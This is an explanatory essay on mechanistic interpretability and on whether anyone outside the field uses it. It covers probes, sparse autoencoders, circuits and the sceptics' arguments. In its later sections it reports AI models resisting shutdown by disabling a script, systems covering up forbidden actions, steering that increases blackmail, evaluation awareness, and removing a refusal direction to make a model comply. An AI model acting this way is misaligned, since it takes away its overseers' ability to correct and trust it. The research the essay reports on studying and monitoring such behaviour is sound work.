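# Who uses mechanistic interpretability research outside the field that produces it

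## What the field produces and what counts as outside use

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that studies what happens inside neural networks to explain their behaviour. Developers train a neural network rather than writing it line by line. Training adjusts the network's weights, which number in the billions in a large language model such as Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, until the outputs are right. The developers can inspect every weight and still not know why the model gave a particular answer. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines the field as the study of a network's inner computations to translate them into algorithms that people can understand. Researchers often compare the work to recovering readable source code from a compiled program.

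The field's methods are white-box, meaning they require access to a model's internals, whereas black-box methods use only inputs and outputs. This limits who can use them. Anyone can type a question into Claude, but only Anthropic can look at the numbers the model computes while producing its answer. Outsiders can examine these computations only in open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights.

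### Reading and changing activations

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer of the model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. Nearly every method in the field starts from these activations.

The simplest tool is the linear probe, a small classifier trained on activations to detect one property, such as a harmful request. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced it for image-recognition networks in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, comparing probes to thermometers placed throughout a network to measure it without changing it. In ResNet-50, a probe misclassified 99% of images when trained on the raw input but only 31% when trained on the output of the last block of layers. The network's processing had therefore made an image's class easier for a probe to detect.

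Here is a probe at work. Suppose an activation had only three numbers (real ones have far more), and that training had given the probe the weights (1.5, 0.5, −2) and a constant of −0.5. A request arrives and produces the activation (2, −1, 0.5). The probe multiplies the numbers pairwise and adds everything up:

2 × 1.5 + (−1) × 0.5 + 0.5 × (−2) − 0.5 = 1.0

A standard function converts this score to a value between 0 and 1, in this case 0.73. If the operator sets the threshold at 0.7, the system flags the request. Another request, with the activation (0.5, 2, 1), scores −0.75, which converts to 0.32, and passes. With a threshold of 0.8, both would pass, so a higher threshold reduces false alarms but misses more attacks.

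In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) give this formula for the simplest probe they tested at Google DeepMind, with the score averaged over all the tokens of a prompt. Their better probes are more elaborate, but all of them add only a little arithmetic, because the model has to compute the activations anyway to answer.

A probe's high score shows that the activations contain some information, but not that the model uses it. Early probing studies of language models had a worse problem. According to *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), many probes seemed to extract more information from random numbers than from a trained model's representations. Critics blamed the lack of baselines, the simpler methods that researchers compare a new tool against. A good score means little without that comparison.

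Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations or subtracting one from them. A direction is a list of numbers of the same length as the activation. Adding (1, 0, 0) to the activation above turns it into (3, −1, 0.5), and the model continues computing with the new values. If the output changes in the expected way, the researcher has causal evidence that a probe alone cannot give.

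To train a probe, a researcher has to know in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) removes that requirement. It is a network trained to split activations into many features, few of them active at once, in the hope that each has a readable meaning. Single neurons mostly lack one, since the same neuron may respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and spreads each concept over many of them. An SAE first computes a strength $f_i$ for each feature. It then rebuilds the original activation $x$ by adding up the features' directions $d_i$ in proportion to those strengths:

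$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i d_i$$

Here $b$ is a constant vector. Training penalises both the gap between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ and the total strength of the active features. The second penalty keeps most features at zero.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic was then selling. The largest had 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both pictures and text, although the SAE was trained only on text. About 65% of the features in the largest SAE never became active in a sample of ten million tokens, and the rebuilt activations could leave up to about a third of the variation in the original activations unexplained. Templeton and colleagues say they have no rigorous way to check whether the features capture what the model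 computes.

Features are at best parts of an explanation. A circuit is a set of connected model components that together carry out an identifiable computation. One well-known circuit completes repeated patterns. Given "ABABA", some components locate an earlier "A", others identify what followed it, and the model predicts "B".

An attribution graph is a partial map of such a computation for a single prompt. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) first train a substitute for parts of the model, built from sparse features much like an SAE's. They then run the prompt, make each active feature a node, and draw an edge between two nodes wherever one feature directly affects the other. Pruning typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about a fifth, but the pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

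The best-known example comes from the companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), in which Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas lead to features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". There is also a more direct path from Dallas to Austin. Because the graph describes the stand-in and only indirectly the model, the team tested it on the model itself. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is among the field's clearest results, but it was selected from the successes, and the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts the team tried.

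Two newer tools put activations into words. One is the Jacobian lens, which Anthropic researchers described in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It refines the logit lens, an older method that feeds an activation from the middle of the model straight into the final step that picks the next word. The logit lens works badly in early layers because later layers change how the model encodes things. The Jacobian lens therefore estimates, for each layer, how a small change in an activation would shift the model's output, now or later in the text, averaged over a thousand prompts. It uses this estimate to turn a particular activation into a ranked list of words that the model is disposed to produce. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, the list included "halfway" and "done", which appear in neither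 the prompt nor the answer. The basic version of the lens covers only concepts that fit in a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers.

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) produces whole paragraphs. It pairs a model that turns an activation into text with a model that rebuilds the activation from that text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train the two together and reward them when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. The idea is that a description good enough to rebuild the activation must contain much of the information in it. In their tests, the rebuilt activations captured 60 to 80% of the variation in the originals. But this objective does not require the text to be true, or even legible. The researchers keep it legible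 by first training both models on ordinary text summaries and then penalising drift.

The text can therefore be wrong. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plain-language account of the method, includes an explanation that wrongly places the words "Wearing my white jacket" in the prompt. An NLA also generates hundreds of tokens for each activation, which takes too much compute for large-scale monitoring. Anthropic has so far used NLAs mainly in alignment audits, which investigate a model for hidden or unintended behaviour.

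### Findings, methods, software and trained artefacts

This work reaches other people as findings, methods, software and trained artefacts. A finding is a claim about how a particular model does something, such as the two steps from Dallas to Austin. A method is a procedure that another team can follow on its own model, such as the recipe for training an SAE. Some groups also publish software. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a library that generates attribution graphs for popular open-weight models, with an interactive display on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model internals. A trained artefact is something already fitted to a particular model, such as an SAE, a lens or an NLA. The *Jacobian Lens* folder on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, holds lenses of this kind under a permissive licence. A ready-made NLA saves a lot of work, because training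 one requires running reinforcement learning on two copies of a language model.

Each form leaves different evidence. Citations will probably show when a scientist uses a finding, but not when an engineer merely remembers it. Software and artefacts should be the easiest to count, but sometimes nobody counts them. For example, Hugging Face does not track downloads of the lenses, according to a notice on their page.

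The forms also differ in who can use them. An artefact is specific to the model it was fitted to. Claude 3 Sonnet, the model Templeton and colleagues studied, was proprietary, so outsiders could copy their method but could not run it on that model. Lack of skill is another barrier, since Anthropic concedes that the outputs of SAEs and attribution graphs are complex objects that trained researchers have to interpret with care. A hospital or a ministry could easily install the software and have nobody on staff who can interpret the output. NLAs lower this barrier by producing fluent text, but the text may be false, which is a problem for readers who cannot check it.

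### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

To say whether outsiders use the field's work, one has to know which work is the field's. Saphra and Wiegreffe found four meanings of "mechanistic interpretability" in circulation, two about the content of the research and two about the people who do it. For a linear probe running inside a product, they lead to different answers:

| Meaning | What it covers | Does the probe count? |
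|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Research that uncovers causal mechanisms inside a network | Not without experiments showing that the model relies on what the probe reads |
| Broad technical | Any research that describes a model's internals | Yes |
| Narrow cultural | Research from the community that grew up around the term | It depends who built it |
| Broad cultural | All interpretability research | Yes |

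Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the history of the two cultural meanings. Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020, in a series of posts by OpenAI researchers about image-recognition networks. He wanted to distinguish the study of circuits from the dominant way of explaining such networks, which was to highlight the pixels that mattered most. This approach was new to people who worked on images. But researchers from the project moved to Anthropic and in 2021 turned to language models, where others had been doing similar work for years. Specialists in language processing had published probing studies since 2016 and held their own workshop, BlackBoxNLP, since 2018. In 2020 the conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics gave them a main track called "Interpretability and Analysis" (IA). That name is now the label for the wider research area in language processing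 that includes mechanistic interpretability, and the main citation study of the field uses it as its category.

Most of the newcomers did not know this literature. Many came from outside language processing, and some from outside machine learning, often because they believed that advanced AI might threaten human survival and that understanding it would help. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their work on forums such as LessWrong, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops, and the older group was often unaware that the forums existed. Some in the wider AI safety community argued against publishing at all, for fear of speeding up dangerous capabilities. When the newcomers began to publish at conferences, the reception was irritable, with the language researcher Jacob Andreas referring to "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again".

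Saphra and Wiegreffe have both published in the older tradition, which may bias their account of who ignored whom. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka give much the same account, but they cite Saphra and Wiegreffe for it, so it is hardly independent evidence. The blurring of the term is easier to confirm. In 2022 Neel Nanda, a leading figure in the newer community, wrote in a popular guide that the field "feels distinct", without strictly defining it. He classed activation patching, in which a researcher copies activations from one run of a model into another, as mechanistic, but he classed the paper he credited with the technique as not mechanistic.

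Nanda also co-wrote the Gemini study, which makes it the hardest borderline case. Google DeepMind runs misuse probes in versions of Gemini that the public uses, and Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed the deployment. This is a success for the newer community if the work is classified by who did it. But the idea is older, and Kramár and colleagues credit linear probes to Alain and Bengio, who described them four years before Olah's term existed. The study also hardly fits the narrow technical meaning, because a probe can catch attacks without anyone knowing how the model works. Its keywords include "interpretability" but not "mechanistic". The same questions would apply to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which combines a linear probe on Claude's activations with separate classifiers.

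The Gemini probes seem to be ordinary classifiers that take activations as input, though people trained in mechanistic interpretability made them work on long prompts and at the scale of a public product. The probes are good evidence that researchers from this community make things that others use, but weak evidence that reverse-engineering networks, the project that gave the field its name, has proved useful.

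The labels have since begun to merge. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) notes the narrow cultural sense of the term but adopts a broader one that includes earlier work on language and vision. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2026), a survey by Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, counts among its authors Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackBoxNLP, and Samuel Marks, who also worked on Anthropic's NLAs. It still finds little unity in the field, with most studies relying on ad hoc evaluations.

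Merging may be good for the science, but it makes counting harder. A Web of Science search by Kowalska and Kwaśnicka returned 23 publications for 2024 that matched both "mechanistic interpretability" and "machine learning", compared with 960 for "interpretable machine learning". They warn that such searches miss blog posts and papers on the subject that don't use the term. The least misleading approach is probably to count tools in the broad technical sense, which includes probes, and to ask separately who invented each tool and who built the version in use.

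### How deep the use goes, and how far away the user is

An outside user is a person or organization that uses a result without belonging to the research community that produced it. This definition covers both a professor who mentions SAEs in a footnote and a company that screens every customer's request with a probe, so it helps to place each case on two scales.

One way to classify outside use is by depth. The shallowest use is citing a result. The next is applying it in other research, for instance by training an SAE on a model of interest. At the third level, the result informs a decision, such as whether to release a model or which training data to repair. At the fourth, a tool runs in a product and acts on real requests without a researcher watching. At the deepest level, a law, standard or contract requires the use.

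Outside users can also be ranked by their distance from the field. The nearest is another team in the same company, which has access to the weights and can ask the researchers what a feature means. Another company usually has neither advantage. Further away are other disciplines, which have their own questions and standards of proof, and then governments, which may have to rely on a method that no one on their staff could rebuild.

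A case can be high on one scale and low on the other. The Gemini probes run in a product, but the people who developed them work for the same firm as the people who deployed them. A biologist who trains an SAE on a protein model is much further from the field but has only reached research use. Depth also does not measure value, since one finding that stops a bad release may do more good than a probe that runs for a year and catches little, and a legislator could require a method that does not work.

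Some uses are also easier to observe than others. Citations are public, but a decision inside a company becomes known only if the company describes it, usually in a system card, the document in which a developer reports tests of a model it releases. So for uses that affect decisions close to the field, most of the evidence comes from companies that developed the tools themselves, and they have little reason to write about the times a tool produced no useful information.

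## The case that the field mostly serves itself

Sceptics have a simple explanation for why outside use of interpretability is hard to find: there may be very little of it, because nothing in the way the field works requires any. This view is older than most of the field's current tools, and several of the people who hold it have done interpretability research themselves. No single text contains the whole argument, but together the main ones support something like this:

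1. Researchers choose the tasks on which they test their methods, and they tend to choose tasks where the methods work.
2. They judge the results by criteria of their own, such as whether an explanation looks convincing or whether a method beats other interpretability methods.
3. They publish for each other, and their reviewers reward new methods more than working applications.
4. They seldom compare a method with what a practitioner would otherwise use, such as a better prompt or better training data.
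5. So the number of papers, tools and researchers can keep growing whether or not anyone outside benefits.

On its own, this shows only that the field's growth is not evidence of its usefulness. A field could work this way and still produce things that outsiders want, as pure mathematics does. The claim that interpretability mostly serves itself also needs evidence that outsiders get little from it. The sceptics also disagree about what is wrong. Some want stricter standards of evidence, while others doubt that explaining models from the inside is a sensible aim.

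### Tasks that suit the methods

Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Transparent AI*, reviewed more than 300 works on the internals of neural networks and called the status quo "largely unproductive". They complained of pervasive cherry-picking, with many papers showcasing individual successes, often on toy models, although some methods worked on only a fraction of examples. They recommended testing methods on tasks chosen at random or by an adversary, and saying so when a method succeeds only in limited cases.

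Stephen Casper, who co-wrote the survey, took the criticism further in a series of blog posts that began with *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence (EIS) I* (2023). The fifth post, *EIS V: Blind Spots in AI Safety Interpretability Research*, argues that easy tasks hide the hardest part of explaining a network mechanistically, which is coming up with a program that matches what the network computes. A person can do this by hand for a toy task, but if the program is easy to write, there was no need for a neural network in the first place. Casper therefore did not expect success on toy tasks to carry over to large models.

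A commenter replied that solving toy problems has often led scientists to theories that helped with real ones. Casper did not dispute this, but he thought toy work should eventually lead to competitive engineering, and he saw no clear trend towards it in six years of research on circuits.

Casper also tested this. In February 2023 he published two small trained networks and challenged researchers to recover the rule he had used to label the training data. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn attempted both at a hackathon. Their write-up, *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, gives a solution to the first, a classifier of handwritten digits, which Casper confirmed. The second network sorted pairs of numbers into two classes. According to Casper's *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, they explained how this network worked but argued that nobody could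 feasibly recover the rule from it, and he accepted the solution with some reservations. These results are a fair response to the charge that researchers succeed only on tasks they pick themselves, but both networks were toy models, and nobody outside the field needed the answers.

### Home-made standards of success

Suppose a researcher generates the image that most excites a particular neuron, and it looks like a dog. Räuker and colleagues consider this the weakest kind of evidence that the neuron detects dogs, because relying on it means treating a hypothesis as a conclusion. Predicting that the neuron will respond more to pictures of dogs than to other pictures, and then checking, is somewhat better. They most want proof that the interpretation helps an engineer do something, such as construct inputs that fool the model, edit its behaviour predictably or find a flaw planted in it.

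The caution has some basis. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) describe a 2021 study of the language model BERT. The sentences that most strongly activated one neuron seemed to share a pattern, but the pattern disappeared when the researchers switched to another dataset.

The field has responded by building shared tests. *MIB*, a benchmark presented at a machine learning conference in 2025, compares methods on four tasks and five models. One track scores how well a method locates the components that matter for a task, and another scores how well it isolates the variables a model uses in its computation. This makes it harder for researchers to choose a measure that favours their own method. But it does not address the sceptics' main complaint, because someone who wants to stop a chatbot from inventing sources does not particularly need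 to know precisely which components are involved.

The most thorough recent version of this criticism comes from inside the field, in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* by Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026). The co-authors include Saphra and Wiegreffe, who have written on the history of the word "mechanistic", and a researcher at Google DeepMind. They say that interpretability lacks evaluation criteria rather than methods, and they object to comparing interpretability methods only with each other, which they call "grading on a curve". They want the field to change how it measures success, not to shrink.

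### Writing for colleagues

Casper accused interpretability researchers in the AI safety community of insularity. He had often heard them advise junior colleagues to start projects rather than read much of the literature. His main example was the mixing of concepts within neurons. Deep learning researchers had studied it as "entanglement" since 2012, while the safety community wrote about much the same problem as "polysemanticity" and "superposition". In the survey he had co-written, only four of the 21 subsections on methods drew a significant part of their content from the safety community, and only one was about circuits.

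Some readers found this overstated. One objected to the word "reinventing" for work that only resembled an older field, and another argued that reframing old ideas is valuable in itself. Insularity among researchers also doesn't imply a lack of users, since a group could ignore every earlier paper on a subject and still build something that a company wants.

Incentives seem more relevant. According to Orgad and colleagues, reviewers accept papers for methodological novelty alone and may dismiss practical demonstrations as "merely engineering". At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submissions had at least one reviewer who complained that the work was not actionable enough. That is a lot for a workshop on this subject, although most submissions drew no such complaint. Orgad and colleagues concede that mainstream machine learning has the same incentives, but they think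 new methods there also have to show gains on established benchmarks.

The field may also be able to grow without any demand from users, because newcomers enjoy the work. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who had taught interpretability, called it a very powerful attractor for students. He reported that 14 of the 16 research projects at the end of one AI safety training course were about interpretability, and that Apart Research's interpretability hackathons drew about three times as many participants as its other hackathons.

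### The missing comparison

In *EIS II*, the second post of his series, Casper tells a parable based on a real failure. In 2015 users found that a Google image classifier often labelled Black people as gorillas. In the parable, Alice, a gifted mechanistic researcher, traces the neurons and weights that seem responsible. Another researcher edits the model based on her findings, and it begins to label many gorillas as humans. Bob, who knows nothing about neural networks, notices that the training data contains very few images of Black people. He suggests adding more and retraining the model, which mostly solves the problem. Alice's work is more publishable, but an engineer would prefer Bob's.

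The parable is invented, and a commenter pointed out that Google had chosen neither approach. As of 2018, its classifier did not label anything as a gorilla. This arguably supports Casper's argument, since the fix that engineers used was even cruder than Bob's. Another commenter compared interpretability to early electric cars, which were worse than petrol cars in every respect except promise, and said people were right to judge those cars gently. The comparison is reasonable for deciding what research to fund, but it implies that a buyer at the time was better off with petrol.

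Ryan Greenblatt, then at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gave Casper three reasons why useful tools might not exist yet. Researchers could have a clear plan that still lacks some components. They could have only a rough idea that the work must help eventually. Or they could be in the field because it is interesting, prestigious or well paid. Greenblatt would not worry if the first reason were the main one. But he thought the second was very common among people who worked on interpretability to reduce extreme risks, and he worried that it led them to allocate resources badly.

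The essay *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects to the comparison itself. It says that interpretability has drawbacks that black-box methods do not, so a field that judges itself against them will keep whatever does well in the comparison and drop work that produces understanding. This may well be right about the science, but it doesn't settle the question of outside use, because a company choosing a filter will make the comparison anyway. The record in such comparisons has been poor. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, a blogger's guide to the field, says that attempts to apply one family of the field's tools generally failed to beat simpler methods.

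### Doubts about the aim itself

Räuker, Casper and Orgad all want better interpretability research, but Segerie wanted much less of it. He went through Neel Nanda's list of 20 ways the work might reduce the risks of advanced AI and rejected nearly all of them. His general objection was that whatever one wants to do with interpretability, "it is probably better to do it without it".

Segerie focused mostly on deception, which he took to be the field's main motivation. He objected to the idea of listing all of a model's features and looking for dangerous ones, because features are not dangerous by themselves. A feature that responds to guns could belong to a violent system or to one that recognises guns in order to report them. Researchers might also find nothing in a deceptive model if it is not thinking about deception while they inspect it. He thought it would be easier to test behaviour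 or to read the reasoning that models write out in English before they answer. The second alternative depends on capable models having to reason in readable text, which he thought was about 60% likely.

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, called this the wrong type of reasoning to apply to new science, since breakthroughs open up possibilities that are very hard to imagine beforehand. *Against Blanket Arguments Against Interpretability* argues that to dismiss the whole field, Segerie has to show that it would make no noticeable difference to safety in the vast majority of possible futures, so the field's defenders may rely on plausible assumptions without ruling out every exception. Even if both replies are right about what interpretability might become, Segerie could still have been right that hardly anyone was using it in 2023.

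Another of his complaints counts against the view that the field mostly serves itself. He warned that interpretability was helping developers make models more capable, and cited research on induction heads, the components that complete repeated patterns. Orgad and colleagues credit the same research with influencing the design of Mamba, a language model architecture, and list it as a success. Whether or not this was good for safety, people used the result to build something.

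Hendrycks and Hiscott have a more fundamental objection. They compare AI models to the weather, which meteorologists do not predict by tracing molecules. A leading model's weights take up terabytes, but an explanation has to fit in about a paragraph for a person to hold it in mind. That much compression loses rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones. They also review a decade of methods that lost their early promise. In one 2023 study, Google DeepMind researchers spent months finding the components that a 70-billion-parameter model used for one task, but those components performed worse when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott call the returns "roughly nonexistent" and want to scale the field down, but not end it.

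Their case is weaker than it looks. Their list of failures includes saliency maps, which highlight parts of an image and belong to the approach that Olah wanted to distinguish his work from. The alternative they recommend, representation engineering, reads and changes patterns of activity across many neurons. This is close to probing and steering, so under the broad technical meaning of mechanistic interpretability, they are arguing for one part of the field against another. Hendrycks also has a stake in the argument because he has worked on representation engineering. The argument from complexity does make a complete explanation of a large model look unlikely, but a user may need only a partial one.

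### What would refute the view

The weakest part of the case is the evidence that outsiders get little from the research. Casper asserted that there was a "significant gap" between the research and engineering applications. In an undated position paper, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues make a similar claim about explanation methods in general, including SAEs, saying that people often generate explanations and then discard them. Segerie recalled organising two hackathons on a problem that seemed to suit interpretability. He strongly encouraged participants to use it, but nobody did. He admitted that this was weak evidence.

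Some of the checkable claims Segerie made in 2023 have held up poorly. He said that no interpretability technique was publicly known to run in production in a leading model such as ChatGPT. Gemini is now a counterexample, if probes count as an interpretability technique. He also doubted that anyone would learn radically new things by looking inside a network, and cited a study of the chess program AlphaZero that had yielded no new strategies. Orgad and colleagues report that Schut and colleagues have since extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero that grandmasters could learn.

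Two counterexamples do not refute a claim about what the field *mostly* does. The following observations would count against it more heavily:

- **Changed decisions.** Orgad and colleagues count something as an action only if people would not have taken it without the insight. A developer that delays a release because of what a white-box method found would meet this standard, provided that ordinary testing had not already given it sufficient reason. The report would be more convincing if it came from someone who had not developed the method.
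- **Preference over a simpler tool.** A practitioner compares a white-box method with a good prompt or an ordinary classifier on a real task, chooses the white-box method and is still using it a year later.
- **Success in a blind search.** Investigators who do not know what is wrong with a model find the flaw with white-box methods, while a similar team without them fails or takes much longer.
- **Growth in step with the research.** Outside use rises roughly as fast as the number of papers and researchers. Without this, a few good cases are compatible with a field that mainly supplies itself.

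To answer Hendrycks and Hiscott, someone would have to show that knowing a mechanism, such as a particular circuit, let an outsider do something they could not have done with a probe or a prompt. Citations within the field would not show this, nor would a law requiring explanations that nobody reads. A successful probe would probably not persuade them either, since it resembles what they already recommend.

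## The cases for use now and for patient basic science

Those who reject the sceptics' view disagree about why interpretability is worth doing. Some say it already helps developers find out what is wrong with their models. Others say it can help if researchers choose their problems differently. Still others think present use is the wrong test, because understanding neural networks is a long scientific project whose uses nobody can predict. The teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both moved towards quicker results since 2025, and in explaining why, they have made some frank admissions about their earlier work.

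### A scan for AI models

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued that many of AI's risks arise because nobody understands how the models work. A developer who cannot look inside a model has to judge it by its behaviour, which he compared to finding out whether people are terrorists by asking them. The developer also can find jailbreaks, prompts that bypass a model's safeguards, only by trying prompts until one works.

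Amodei also had users outside AI companies in mind. Lenders cannot use an opaque model to assess mortgages where the law requires them to explain their decisions. Biologists have models that predict DNA and protein sequences well, but they often cannot understand the patterns behind the predictions. He said Anthropic would try to apply interpretability commercially, especially in industries that highly value explanations.

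Amodei's long-term aim was something like an MRI scan for AI models. A developer would scan a new model for problems such as a tendency to lie or seek power, adjust its training and scan it again. Amodei bet strongly that this would be possible within five to ten years, and he said Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. He considered the work urgent because he thought AI might amount to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" as soon as 2026 or 2027.

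This was mostly a promise. After describing the features and circuits that Anthropic had found, Amodei asked "So what?" and conceded that a gap remained between theory and practical value. His evidence that the gap was closing was an experiment in which one team planted a flaw in a model and several other teams looked for it. More than one team succeeded, and some of them used interpretability tools productively. But the flaw was artificial, and Amodei did not say whether teams without the tools did worse.

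Anthropic now makes stronger claims. It says that its interpretability team increasingly applies its methods to real models, and that techniques for describing a model's inner workings in plain language make unsafe behaviour and dishonest reasoning easier to detect. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December 2026, goes further and says that present-day safety work needs interpretability, mainly because of what the newest models can do and have done.

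Developers usually look for misbehaviour by reading a model's answers and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Lindsey worries that this will work less well as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This weakens Segerie's suggestion that developers could read the chain of thought instead of doing interpretability, but it doesn't show that white-box monitors work. They would still have to catch things that a reader of the chain of thought would miss.

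Lindsey's other reason is that AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. After an incident like this, the developer has to work out what happened and explain it to the public. The explanation often depends on what the model was "thinking" when it acted, or on what in its situation led it to act. Lindsey considers these natural questions for interpretability, and his team has recently put a lot of effort into such investigations.

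He also says the team has given lower priority to what was historically its main goal, to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks by breaking them down into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the past year it has turned to work that it expects to affect AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to new research on model cognition at different levels of abstraction. In 2025 Amodei had based much of his optimism on the older programme, particularly the results on circuits. So Anthropic's claims of usefulness have grown while the research that was supposed to make the field useful has become a lower priority.

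### A goal, a measurable task and a time limit

Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change a year earlier. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, describe a shift from near-complete reverse engineering to what they call pragmatic interpretability. Their ultimate aim is for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can, to turn out well. They think that researchers easily fool themselves about their progress towards such a distant aim, and they recommend a procedure to prevent this:

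1. Choose a goal that would be a real step towards the ultimate aim. They call this a North Star. One example is to stop models from acting differently when they recognise a test.
2. Choose a proxy task, a measurable stand-in for the goal that researchers can attempt on today's models. Here, they could take a current model that behaves better in tests and try to suppress the difference. A proxy task is good only if success at it would convince them that they had come closer to the goal.
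3. Set a time limit on any exploration that does not have a proxy task yet. The team aims for two weeks, and recommends extending the limit no more than once.
4. Check the result against something objective, which can be as simple as predicting what an intervention will do to the model's behaviour. A researcher who cannot find any such check should move on.

The check should not rely purely on the field's own concepts. For example, an SAE feature may seem to represent evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Nanda and colleagues consider this weaker evidence than a steering direction, built from test-related prompts, that makes the model blackmail people more often. This partly addresses the sceptics' complaint that the field judges itself by its own standards.

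They also want researchers to try the simplest methods first, whether or not these look inside the model. Their main example is an experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model had to solve a series of maths problems, and a message warned it that it would shut down if it asked for the next one. It could prevent this by disabling a script, and sometimes it did, even after an explicit request to allow the shutdown. This looked like self-preservation. White-box methods were expensive to use on such a large model, so the team read its chain of thought, which suggested that Gemini was simply confused. It could not finish the maths and also allow the shutdown. When the researchers added to the prompt that the shutdown took absolute precedence, Gemini always complied, and they stopped there. (The research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally still resisted.)

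More exploratory projects can pass the check too. While using SAEs to study why models make things up, Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando came across features that seemed to be active only for people and things the model knew facts about. The SAE had not been trained to find this kind of feature. Steering with these features made the model invent answers where it would otherwise have said "I don't know", or say "I don't know" to easy questions.

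Nanda and colleagues are blunter than Anthropic about the shortcomings of their earlier work. They say they have been disappointed by the progress of ambitious interpretability, including their own. They spent much of 2024 trying to make SAEs rebuild activations more accurately from fewer features, without knowing how a given error would affect anyone using the result. They learned far more from testing SAEs on proxy tasks, where simpler methods often did better, and they then made SAE research a lower priority. They suspect that networks contain some legible structure, which explains the main aspects of a model's behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb, on which the field has made little progress.

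In a talk the next day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) discussed how Anthropic's researchers had suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested. He said that the pursuit of near-complete understanding had been basically useless, and that the researchers had succeeded by subtracting a direction computed from a single pair of prompts. He had also told Robert Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the field's most ambitious vision was probably dead. These remarks are unusually credible because Nanda is one of the field's founding figures and had little to gain from making them. But they are about whether the research achieved its own aims, and a failed research programme can still produce tools that other people use.

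The pragmatic approach may not produce outside users either, even if a team follows it perfectly for years. Nanda and colleagues distinguish it from applied interpretability, whose objective is a real task such as monitoring for misuse. They use proxy tasks only to check their progress toward solving problems with future models.

### Proxy tasks that drift from the goal

A measure tends to stop being a good measure once people optimise for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that detects only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark of such admissions but miss a model that deceived people strategically. They advise researchers to look for flaws in their proxy tasks regularly and to replace any that no longer track the goal.

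The review *Balancing Rigor and Utility* calls this good advice but far too brief, because drift becomes more likely the more researchers optimise a task. A more basic problem is that researchers can notice a proxy task has drifted only if they have some other way of telling how close they are to the goal, and they may not have one when the goal concerns models that do not exist yet.

Some proxy tasks are doubtful substitutes for real cases. Nanda and colleagues discuss an exercise very like the one Amodei described, in which researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and their colleagues tried to discover it. Nanda and colleagues admire the work, but note that the investigators received a dataset containing some of the suspicious documents used to train the model, so some of the solutions amounted to an elaborate text search. They very much doubt that this would work on a real case.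 This is a problem for Anthropic's claims as well as for the pragmatic approach, because success in such exercises is part of the evidence that the tools are useful.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* warns that such tasks could crowd out understanding, and argues that researchers should commit either to understanding the model or to improving a metric. It cites NLAs as work that may do neither. A reader cannot trace which part of an activation led to which part of an NLA's text, so the text is not a mechanistic explanation, and its errors are a serious fault if the NLA is used as a monitor.

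The choice is probably less stark than this, because a proxy task can also test understanding. For example, an earlier paper from Nanda's circle claimed that a single direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses harmful requests. If so, removing that direction should make the model comply, which anyone with access to the weights can test. The task measures behaviour, but the researchers could predict the result only because they had understood something about the model.

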